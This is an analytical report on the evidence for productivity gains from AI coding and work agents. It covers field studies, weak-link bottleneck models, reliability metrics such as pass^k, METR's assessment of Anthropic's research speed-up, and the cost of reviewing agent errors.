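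The 24% therefore applies to keen, active programmers and is not a safe estimate for colleagues who have to be told to use an agent. It may also understate the effect of AI as a whole, because Microsoft's engineers had already used Copilot for code completion and chat for years, and the study measured only what command-line agents added.

The authors disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns the company that makes Copilot. Those ties don't make the result wrong, but other researchers can't easily check it because the usage and personnel records are private.

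### What a pull request leaves out

Even if the agents caused the whole increase, it may not show how much more work engineers did, because a merged pull request can contain a one-word correction or a month's work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the count is inflated by small, frequent changes and may miss costs such as more complicated code. One of their results suggests that the kind of work matters. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it, compared with 11.4% for those who used only Claude Code, although developers elsewhere generally rated Claude Code higher for autonomous work. Copilot may suit Microsoft better, or engineers may have saved Claude Code for bigger jobs, which would produce fewer, larger pull requests and make the tool look worse on this measure.

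*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines the extra pull requests at a company that had issued a "2x" mandate. The researchers used titles and labels to sort the pull requests into new functionality, bug fixes, maintenance and reversals of earlier changes. After the mandate, those labelled as AI work were 8 percentage points more likely to be bug fixes, counting only pull requests whose titles were clear enough to sort. Developers might have been clearing a backlog of old faults, which would be a gain, or they might have been repairing mistakes that the agents had just introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no record of what each pull request achieved. A simple count would treat both as extra output.

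### Work records from 500 companies

In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton instead analysed about 17 million entries that teams at 500 firms made in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking tasks. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams and published the results on its website. Chen and Stratton counted a firm as having adopted AI from the date it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. They tested whether its workers went on to complete a larger share of their monthly tasks within ten days, allowing for differences between workers and between months.

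They did, and the improvement was larger for coding tasks that need little knowledge of the company than for administrative or security work. This difference helps rule out other causes, such as a better manager hired in the same month as the firm bought Copilot, who should have sped up both kinds of work. But a ten-day cutoff is crude, because it counts cutting a task from 11 days to nine as an improvement and misses a cut from eight days to two. A licence also shows only that the firm paid for the tool, not that a given worker used it.

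Chen and Stratton also checked how workers used the time they saved. Before adoption, 54% of a worker's tasks were of the kind AI helps with most, and adoption raised that share by one percentage point. If anything, engineers got slightly more coding work, although advocates had hoped they would move on to planning and design. Chen and Stratton caution that the tools they studied were interactive and that agents may have very different effects.

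According to Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary paper by the same two economists, coding got faster and its quality did not fall, but firms did not ship significantly more features. Jellyfish's head of research, Arcolano, reached a much more positive conclusion from the company's more recent data. *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* compares more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Companies where over three-quarters of engineers used AI regularly completed up to 56% more "epics" (large pieces of work made up of many tasks) per 100 engineers than companies where fewer than a quarter did.

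The tools may have improved between the two analyses. But Arcolano compared different companies, and a company where nearly every engineer uses AI may also be younger, better organised or less burdened with old software. Chen and Stratton used the sounder method of comparing workers before and after their firm bought a licence. Following the same 700 companies as their use of AI grew would show how much of the 56% remains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains on tasks led to smaller gains in finished software.

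### Outside software

There is less evidence about most office work than about programming, because programming leaves a more detailed record of who did what and when. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time but did not detectably change their mix of tasks. That experiment was about generative AI in general, not agents specifically.

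The most striking figures for agents come from Perplexity, an AI company whose Search product answers questions and whose Computer product is an agent that carries out whole tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a task took 36 minutes with Computer, compared with 269 minutes for a person who had only Search to help. That is 87% less time, and the estimated cost was 94% lower.

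To hold the task constant, the researchers found 10,000 cases in which the same user had sent nearly identical opening requests to both products. They then took the agent's actions that Search could not have handled and estimated how long an experienced person would need to do them by hand, without observing anyone do so. The agent's 36 minutes are also partly an assumption, because Computer ran for an average of 26 minutes and the researchers allowed ten more for human supervision.

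In a separate account of the work, Yang treats the figures as rough orders of magnitude. On average, the time advantage would remain even if the estimates for human work were about seven times too high. Using a language model to estimate the human times gave similar results. Interviews with 25 users gave speedups ranging from five to 300 times, which vary too widely to add much evidence.

Those checks deal with errors in the minutes assigned to each step, but not with the assumption that a person would have taken the same steps. Someone with an afternoon to compare five suppliers might phone two of them and choose. Someone else might not compare them at all. Yang's own results offer some evidence of this, since 23% of requests to Computer included a kind of work that the same user had never attempted with Search.

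As with the Bun rewrite, the saving is overstated if nobody would have done the task by hand. In a note on task substitution, METR separates the speed-up on tasks people did before, the speed-up on tasks they choose once they have AI, and the change in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ widely. Suppose a purchasing manager spends ten minutes supervising an agent that produces a market report, which would have taken 269 minutes by hand. She appears to have saved more than four hours. But if the report was worth only an hour of her time, she would never have written it herself, and she has gained the equivalent of 50 minutes. Using the agent was still worthwhile, but the gain is about a fifth of the apparent saving.

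The result also has to be good enough to use. Yang and colleagues report that users expressed dissatisfaction 55% less often with Computer than with Search, judging by the tone of their next message. This measure doesn't capture errors that users haven't yet noticed, such as an invented figure in a spreadsheet.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on 16 realistic tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents alone were 88% to 97% faster than the people, but their work was worse and sometimes included fabricated material. People who used AI for particular steps of their usual routine became 24.3% more efficient. Those who used it to automate the work became 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time checking and debugging.

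Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that 17.7% is probably out of date. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Somebody at Epoch would still have had to finish the job, and a fair measure of the time saved would subtract those hours.

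## Following the gain from task to finished product

When an agent saves a programmer two hours, somebody still has to fit the new code into the rest of the program, review it, test it and publish it before customers can use it. If those steps take as long as before, much of the saving can disappear before the product is finished. Software is a good place to measure this loss because many projects keep detailed public records.

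Demirer and colleagues, economists at MIT and the Wharton School, used such records to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools led these developers to write far more code, but the number of finished releases rose much less.

### From a line of code to a release

A developer writes lines of code in files. When a change makes sense as a unit, the developer records it as a commit, with a short description, so that anyone can undo it later. The developer then puts one or more commits into a pull request for colleagues to review and merge. The merged changes build up in a project, which GitHub calls a repository. From time to time, someone packages the project as a release, a numbered version that users can install.

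AI tools enter this chain at different points. Autocomplete, which GitHub's Copilot offered from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's machine, edit several files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents, such as the remote version of OpenAI's Codex, take on a whole task and return a pull request.

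To find out when each developer started using a tool, Demirer and colleagues obtained confidential Copilot records from Microsoft. For other companies' tools, they searched public code for traces, such as the distinctively named configuration file that Claude Code reads and the labels Codex puts on its pull requests.

### Matching developers with others a year earlier

As in the Microsoft study, developers might adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period. To allow for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had recently been about as active, and submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. For example, they would match someone who adopted Codex on 10 June 2025 with someone who submitted a pull request on 10 June 2024. They then compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

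They chose partners from a year earlier because people who work without AI had become hard to find, as METR also discovered in its second developer trial. By 2025, many developers with no public trace of an agent were probably using one privately, and those who used none may have been unusually inactive. But if something else made developers faster during 2025, this method would attribute that gain to the agent.

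Demirer and colleagues checked for this kind of error by running the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had a burst of activity that didn't last. People who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs the same way on different machines, settled at 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% may overstate the bias. Supervised agents raised commits by much more, 109%.

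Other comparisons support the results. The estimated 36% increase in commits from autocomplete is compatible with the 26% increase in completed tasks in the randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. The gain from Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, while the gain from autocomplete didn't rise in late 2022, when the model behind it stayed the same.

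Each of these percentages is an average of individual developers' percentage changes, so it can overstate the growth in total output. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. The average of their gains is 55%, but together they produce only about 11% more. The distinction matters here because the least active developers gained the most. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. A firm that employs full-time programmers would probably see a gain closer to 62%.

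### How much of the gain reaches a release

The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. The last column shows the sum of the separate effects.

| Step | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
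| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | about +30% |

At these rates, a developer who used to make 100 commits and ten releases a year would make about 280 commits and 13 releases. A manager who counted commits would think the tools had nearly tripled output.

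The combined figures are rougher than the separate ones. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025, so Demirer and colleagues never observed one developer going through the whole change. The release figures also cover far fewer people, because the method includes only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters met this requirement, which also excludes anyone who published their first release with an agent's help.

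Results also varied widely around the 20% average for supervised agents. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and for Codex were 1% and 0%, neither distinguishable from zero. Claude Code may have been the better tool, or its early users may have been better programmers.

Part of the decline from commits to releases would appear even if nothing held developers back. The typical developer in this sample works on at most one project a week, and doubling their output doesn't turn one project into two. A team that publishes on the first of every month will still publish 12 releases a year, with more in each. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of what a release contained or how good it was, so the 30% could understate the gain in finished software.

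The gains measured at the start of the chain may also be overstated. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, which inflates line counts. Demirer and colleagues examined whether developers with agents also split their work into smaller commits, and found that the average number of lines per commit didn't fall. This is only weak reassurance, because wordier code could keep the line count up even if each commit contained less useful work.

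### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a weak-link model. At every step, someone has to do more work on the output of the previous step, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. If AI multiplies the amount of code but the effort available for review stays the same, review limits the final output.

A simplified case with one step and equal weights shows how strong this limit can be:

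*Y = (0.5A^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3)*

Here *Y* is finished output, *A* is the agent's output and *H* is human effort. All three start at 1. The exponent is (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated *σ* at 0.25, which makes the exponent −3. An elasticity this close to zero means that production needs the two inputs in almost fixed proportion.

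Suppose the agent's output doubles while human effort stays at 1. The agent's term drops from 0.5 to 0.5/8, or 0.0625, and the sum in brackets drops from 1 to 0.5625. Finished output rises 21%, to 1.21. If the agent's output grows without limit, its term approaches zero and *Y* approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling the agent's output therefore achieves most of the maximum possible gain of about 26%.

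After that doubling, 10% more agent output would raise finished output by less than 1%, while 10% more human effort would raise it by nearly 9%. A firm in this position should look for ways to free its reviewers' time before paying for a faster agent.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, as the same formula shows with other values of *σ*:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling the agent's output | Gain from unlimited agent output |
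|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1.00 | 41% | no limit |

Doubling the agent's output has a fairly similar effect in all four cases, but the long-run limits differ completely. A firm that has gained 30% so far can't conclude from that figure alone that agents will never add much more.

The full model links the steps from lines of code to releases. For each step after the first, it uses this formula:

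*growth at this step = (θ × (growth at the previous step)^−3 + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)*

Growth here is a multiple, so 1.5 means 50% more. The weight *θ* measures how strongly a step's output responds to the previous step's output, and Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.75. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Starting from that number and applying the formula at each step gives predicted gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for projects (14%) and 9% for releases (10%). That is a good fit for a formula with two adjustable numbers, although five data points can't rule out other formulas.

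With the same two numbers, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, hardly more than the 9% predicted for autocomplete. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must have helped with something other than writing code. Demirer and colleagues think they did, for example by summarising changes and pointing reviewers to the relevant context. A prediction based on the assumption that these agents only write code was about two-thirds below the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests.

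Demirer and colleagues describe their model as highly stylised, and two of its simplifications are important here. First, they estimated the 0.25 from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete acts at only one step, so the figure does not measure how well the agents of late 2026 can replace people. Second, the model holds human effort at the later steps fixed, but in practice a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. In the simplified case, if the agent's output doubles and the effort available for review rises by half, finished output rises by 68%, compared with 21% if review effort stays fixed.

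Firms have some control over whether they make that shift. Chen and Stratton found that earlier AI tools barely changed engineers' mix of tasks, which suggests that managers can't expect the time to move to the weak link by itself.

### More apps without more use

A release has little value if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces and, in three of them, measured how much the applications were used.

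Apple's App Store showed the clearest increase. It added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by 2026. New apps on Google Play had declined for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000 a month. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

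But use of new apps didn't rise. For each month's new apps, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads from the first three months after launch. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals were roughly flat on Apple's and Google's app stores and fell on Chrome, continuing an earlier decline. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

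Total app use has not risen, which is strong evidence against a wave of AI-built hits. Demirer and colleagues also argue that the growing share of unused apps rules out the possibility that people are switching to new apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. That conclusion is too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings drops from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Some users could therefore be better served even though most of the extra apps found almost no audience.

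The marketplace figures also leave out improvements to existing apps. If a bank uses agents to fix faults in an app it launched in 2015, its customers may have a better app, but the count of new apps does not change and customers may not open the app any more often.

### Other explanations for the missing output

The weak-link model attributes the small gain in finished software to human bottlenecks. Other causes could produce similar figures, and a firm would need to respond to them differently.

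Many of the extra projects may have little value. People build only the apps they expect to succeed when each takes months of work, but if an agent can build one in a weekend, a hobbyist can publish a habit tracker that five friends will try. Releases then rise while average use falls, and faster review wouldn't increase demand for such apps. Demirer and colleagues recognise this possibility but couldn't measure quality directly. Comparing experienced publishers with first-time ones would help test it, since an influx of weekend projects should affect use of established publishers' apps much less.

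The totals may also be flat because good new software has become harder for users to find. This is plausible when twice as many apps compete for the same places in search results and recommendations. Discovery would have to be slower than before to explain the flat totals, because Demirer and colleagues gave earlier apps the same three months to attract users. Following the 2025 apps for several years would show whether the good ones eventually catch up.

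A bigger gap in the evidence is software that companies write for themselves. If the pump maker used an agent to build a program that schedules its machine repairs, the program would never appear in an app store, and the code would probably be private. Such programs often have a clear purpose and a known group of users, so helping users find them is less of a problem, but they may need more approvals before anyone can use them.

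GitHub's internal records allow a partial check of the public traces that Demirer and colleagues relied on. In November 2025, the traces identified only 24.2% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, but captured 72.9% of the identified users' use of it. This supports the estimates for developers who do at least some work in public, but doesn't show what happened to the other three-quarters of users.

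Jellyfish's data on private companies are inconclusive, because Chen and Stratton's analysis and Arcolano's differ on how much more work companies finished with AI.

Finally, agents can take over some of the steps that limit output. Demirer and colleagues saw signs of this in 2025. Autonomous agents raised commits by 34% and pull requests by 72%, whereas gains usually shrink from one step to the next. This is consistent with these agents submitting pull requests themselves. In the weak-link model, a tool that helps near the end of the chain raises final output more than an equally powerful tool at the beginning, because fewer human steps remain before release. Agents that could reliably review code and prepare releases might therefore add more finished software than another large increase in coding speed.

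The developers in this study adopted agents by December 2025, and the best agents have improved greatly since then, so the 30% figure is a poor forecast for 2027. The bottleneck could still last longer than the technical progress would suggest, because a firm may want a person to approve a release even after agents become good at reviewing it. How much work that approval takes depends on how often the agent is wrong.

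### Research speed at Anthropic

AI laboratories should be among the easiest places for agents to raise output. Their staff know the tools well and can use new models first, and their research depends on writing code, which is one of the things agents do best. If most of the gain disappears even there, ordinary firms should expect to lose at least as much of it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up even higher, at about 12 times on average. METR's first developer trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates.

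Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain by what a company would accept in place of its AI. The gain is fourfold if the company would be equally happy keeping its AI or giving it up and having its technical staff do everything four times as fast. That includes meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. By that standard, according to the essay, Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached a factor of four in the spring of 2026.

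METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining how much faster Anthropic's research had become. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. In November it published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

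METR considered that estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate rests partly on benchmark scores, combined in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Brinsa also points out that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

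Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which readers would need to test the weak-link explanation. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

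The redactions also affect whether readers can tell if AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of two. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was significant but had not yet reached that level. Working from the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

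Even if the pace of progress has doubled, output per employee may not have. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If a laboratory's research staff grew by half while its pace of progress doubled, progress per researcher would have risen by only a third. Benchmark progress also differs from economic output. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work.

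The gap between a twelvefold speed-up at the desk and a twofold speed-up in model progress is consistent with a weak link, although the poll is too unreliable to measure the gap's size. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. As Brinsa observes, those experiments may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping. Computing time and good judgment about what to try may therefore limit the laboratory more than coding does. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

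### Google DeepMind's conflicting accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress when it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon, one of its newest models, scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

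The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much human effort remains. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that as of September AI was making 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind. Yet only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had stepped in fewer than three times. For the other 88.1%, people still had to set the direction, correct the agent or rewrite important parts.

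The Google and Anthropic results may conflict less than they seem. A speed-up by a factor of 1.3, which METR considered possible at Anthropic, would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in an index that covers only a few new models a year. The two companies also used different indexes and may use agents differently.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a much more positive account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here means AI systems helping people to design, train and debug their successors. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the remark to the Financial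 Times.

Both accounts could be true. Progress may have accelerated after Google compiled its October figures. Or AI could be a major factor even though progress is steady, if improvements have become harder to find and Google now needs AI to keep up its old pace. In that case agents would be valuable to Google even though its capability index showed no change in trend. But an executive's remark about the company's own products is weaker evidence than a measured index. A newer reading of that index would show whether the pace has changed since October.

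## Counting the cost of errors and checking

Two agents that each process 80% of the pump maker's invoices correctly can differ greatly in value. Suppose agent A always succeeds with certain suppliers' invoices and always fails with the rest. The firm can give it the invoices it handles well and leave the others to a clerk. Agent B fails on a random fifth of invoices, so the clerk has to check every invoice. The agents differ in reliability, meaning how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task. An average success rate doesn't capture this difference, and neither does METR's time horizon, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out.

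### How errors add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p^n*. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. That rises to 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 98% at 99.9%.

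That calculation is useful as a warning but is a poor forecast, partly because it treats every error as final. An agent can recover from an error if it runs a test, sees it fail and tries again. Xu and colleagues list verification and recovery among the core abilities of work agents, and note that agents now do part of the checking that people used to do. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of finishing the 20-step task correctly then rises from 36% to 82%.

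Errors also tend to come in clusters. An agent that misreads the supplier's name at step two will look up the wrong contract at step three and write to the wrong company at step four. For a given number of errors, clustering leaves more tasks with no errors. But it can mean that one mistake is repeated across many tasks. A clerk who misunderstands a new tax rule might get a few dozen invoices wrong before a colleague notices, while an agent could make the same mistake on all 2,000 invoices.

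### Succeeding every time

Researchers measure reliability by giving an agent the same task repeatedly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had agents serve simulated customers, then compared the company's database with what it should have contained. It introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds at least once.

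*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formulas for estimating both from *n* trials with *c* successes, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*:

*pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, its pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because any three of those trials include at least one success. A vendor could truthfully report either number.

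Two tests come closer to ordinary office work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to software. A program checked whether the agent had changed the right records and nothing else. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, had 11 models fill in audit workpapers for six invented companies, each with an average of 179 files. The last column of the table shows the chance that an agent would succeed on every attempt at a task, if all attempts at all tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed.

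| Test | Model | Success per attempt | Attempts per task | Success every time | Expected with equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | 25% | 2% |
| Audit workpapers, 2026 | Best of 11 | 69% | 8 | 44% | 5% |
| Business tasks, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Business tasks, 2026 | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Business tasks, 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% | under 0.01% |

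The agents did far better than they would have if every task had the same odds of success, which means that each agent got some tasks right nearly always and others wrong nearly always. They therefore resemble agent A more than agent B. This helps a firm that can work out in advance which tasks an agent will get right.

The audit test result also depends heavily on the standard of success. A workpaper passed only if it met all of about ten checks. If errors on the checks were independent, a 69% pass rate would mean the agents met each check about 96% of the time, but an auditor can't use a workpaper with even one wrong balance. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts still need to review the agents' work. Several of them work, or worked, for the audit company Modus, which knows the job well but also has a commercial interest in the subject.

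Programming agents have the same problem. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), they solved a third to a half as many tasks in all three attempts as they did in at least one.

### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general research and file-handling tasks.

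Some aspects of reliability improved more than others. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their own success rate more realistically. But they still produced different results on repeated runs, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could turn a success into a failure. On GAIA, they were also no better than older models at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A firm needs models that can do this if it wants people to review only the doubtful cases.

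Part of the lag comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. They ran each task five times and scored consistency on it as *(2p − 1)²*, where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. If it improves from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36. The definition separates consistency from ability, as the researchers intended, but scores can stay flat while the number of tasks an agent always gets right grows.

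Results on the business tasks suggest that better models can also be much more dependable. Claude Opus 5 beat Qwen3.8-27B by 15 percentage points on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts at more than four times as many tasks. This compares different models at one time, so it doesn't establish a trend. Rabanser and colleagues measured a trend, but on only two tests, one of which they had cut to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reliability has probably improved since then. But an agent that is right every time on fewer than half of its tasks still needs someone to check its work.

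### When an agent saves time

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. With an agent, the person spends 20 minutes on briefing and review, and redoes the whole task if the agent has failed. The expected time is:

*expected time = 20 + (1 − success rate) × 60*

At an 80% success rate, this comes to 32 minutes, so the agent saves almost half the time. At 50% it comes to 50 minutes, and at one success in three it comes to 60, the same as working by hand. Below that, the agent wastes time. In general, the agent saves time only if its success rate exceeds the time for briefing and review divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a ten-minute task with eight minutes of briefing and review, the agent would have to succeed more than 80% of the time.

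Even an agent that never failed would need those 20 minutes of briefing and review, so in this example it can't make the work more than three times as fast. At an 80% success rate, halving that time would save ten minutes per task. Raising the success rate to 99% instead would save only slightly more.

If the agent's failures are random, giving it a second attempt, with another 20 minutes of briefing and review, cuts the expected time from 32 minutes to about 26. If it always fails on the same tasks, a second attempt raises the expected time to 36 minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes. At a 50% success rate, the example's 20 minutes of briefing and review per attempt becomes 40 minutes per usable result.

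In practice, people often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how much the repair time matters, using figures from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. Using the model would make the work only 1.12 times as fast if the expert redid the rest from scratch, and about 3.6 times as fast if the failures took no time to fix.

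OpenAI said in its announcement that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. GPT-5 is now an old model, but even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the work at most 3.7 times as fast if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result.

### Errors that review misses

The break-even calculation assumes that the reviewer finds every failure. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so neither its final message nor its list of actions clearly showed that the run had failed. The booking system would accept a change even if the agent made it to the wrong customer's reservation.

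Lijo gives a simple way to include missed errors:

*break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra missed errors per task*

If an agent saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks than people make working by hand, it saves time overall only if correcting an error takes less than 600 minutes. In an older experiment that Lijo reanalyses, consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4, a chatbot rather than an agent. Those given GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts finished in 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without GPT-4, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

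A rare error can cost more than all the common ones together. The pump maker's invoice agent saves €3,000 a month after running costs, or €36,000 a year. One extra error a year, or one in 24,000 invoices, would cancel those savings if it sent €36,000 to the wrong account and the firm never got the money back. To rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 72,000 invoices in a row, or three years' worth, without such a mistake. But an agent could also earn back its cost by catching a single large duplicate payment that a tired clerk would have missed.

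How long should a reviewer look? Lijo answers with a model in which checking a draft that contains an error takes five minutes on average to find it. Fixing the error takes ten minutes, and clearing it up later, if the reviewer misses it, takes 600. Checking is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above this threshold:

*threshold = time to find an error ÷ (cost if missed − cost of fixing it) = 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%*

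The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, but less than a minute if the agent is wrong 1% of the time. About 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases, because the reviewer checks the better agent's drafts less. In this model, a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate, until it is so good that nobody needs to check it.

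The model assumes that the reviewer knows how often the agent is wrong. A reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times as accurate as it is can appear to save another 12 minutes per task, but loses about 33 minutes overall after accounting for missed errors. A firm that measures only how quickly its staff finish would mistake that carelessness for a productivity gain.

### What workers report

The European Central Bank asked euro area workers about AI in its June 2026 Consumer Expectations Survey. Among those who used AI at work, 56% said they completed more work and 47% said the quality of their work had improved, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). Among users whose output had not risen, the most common reason was extra review time, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* describes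 as the time needed to check and correct AI's results. Other reasons included a poor fit with the job and worries about keeping control of the work.

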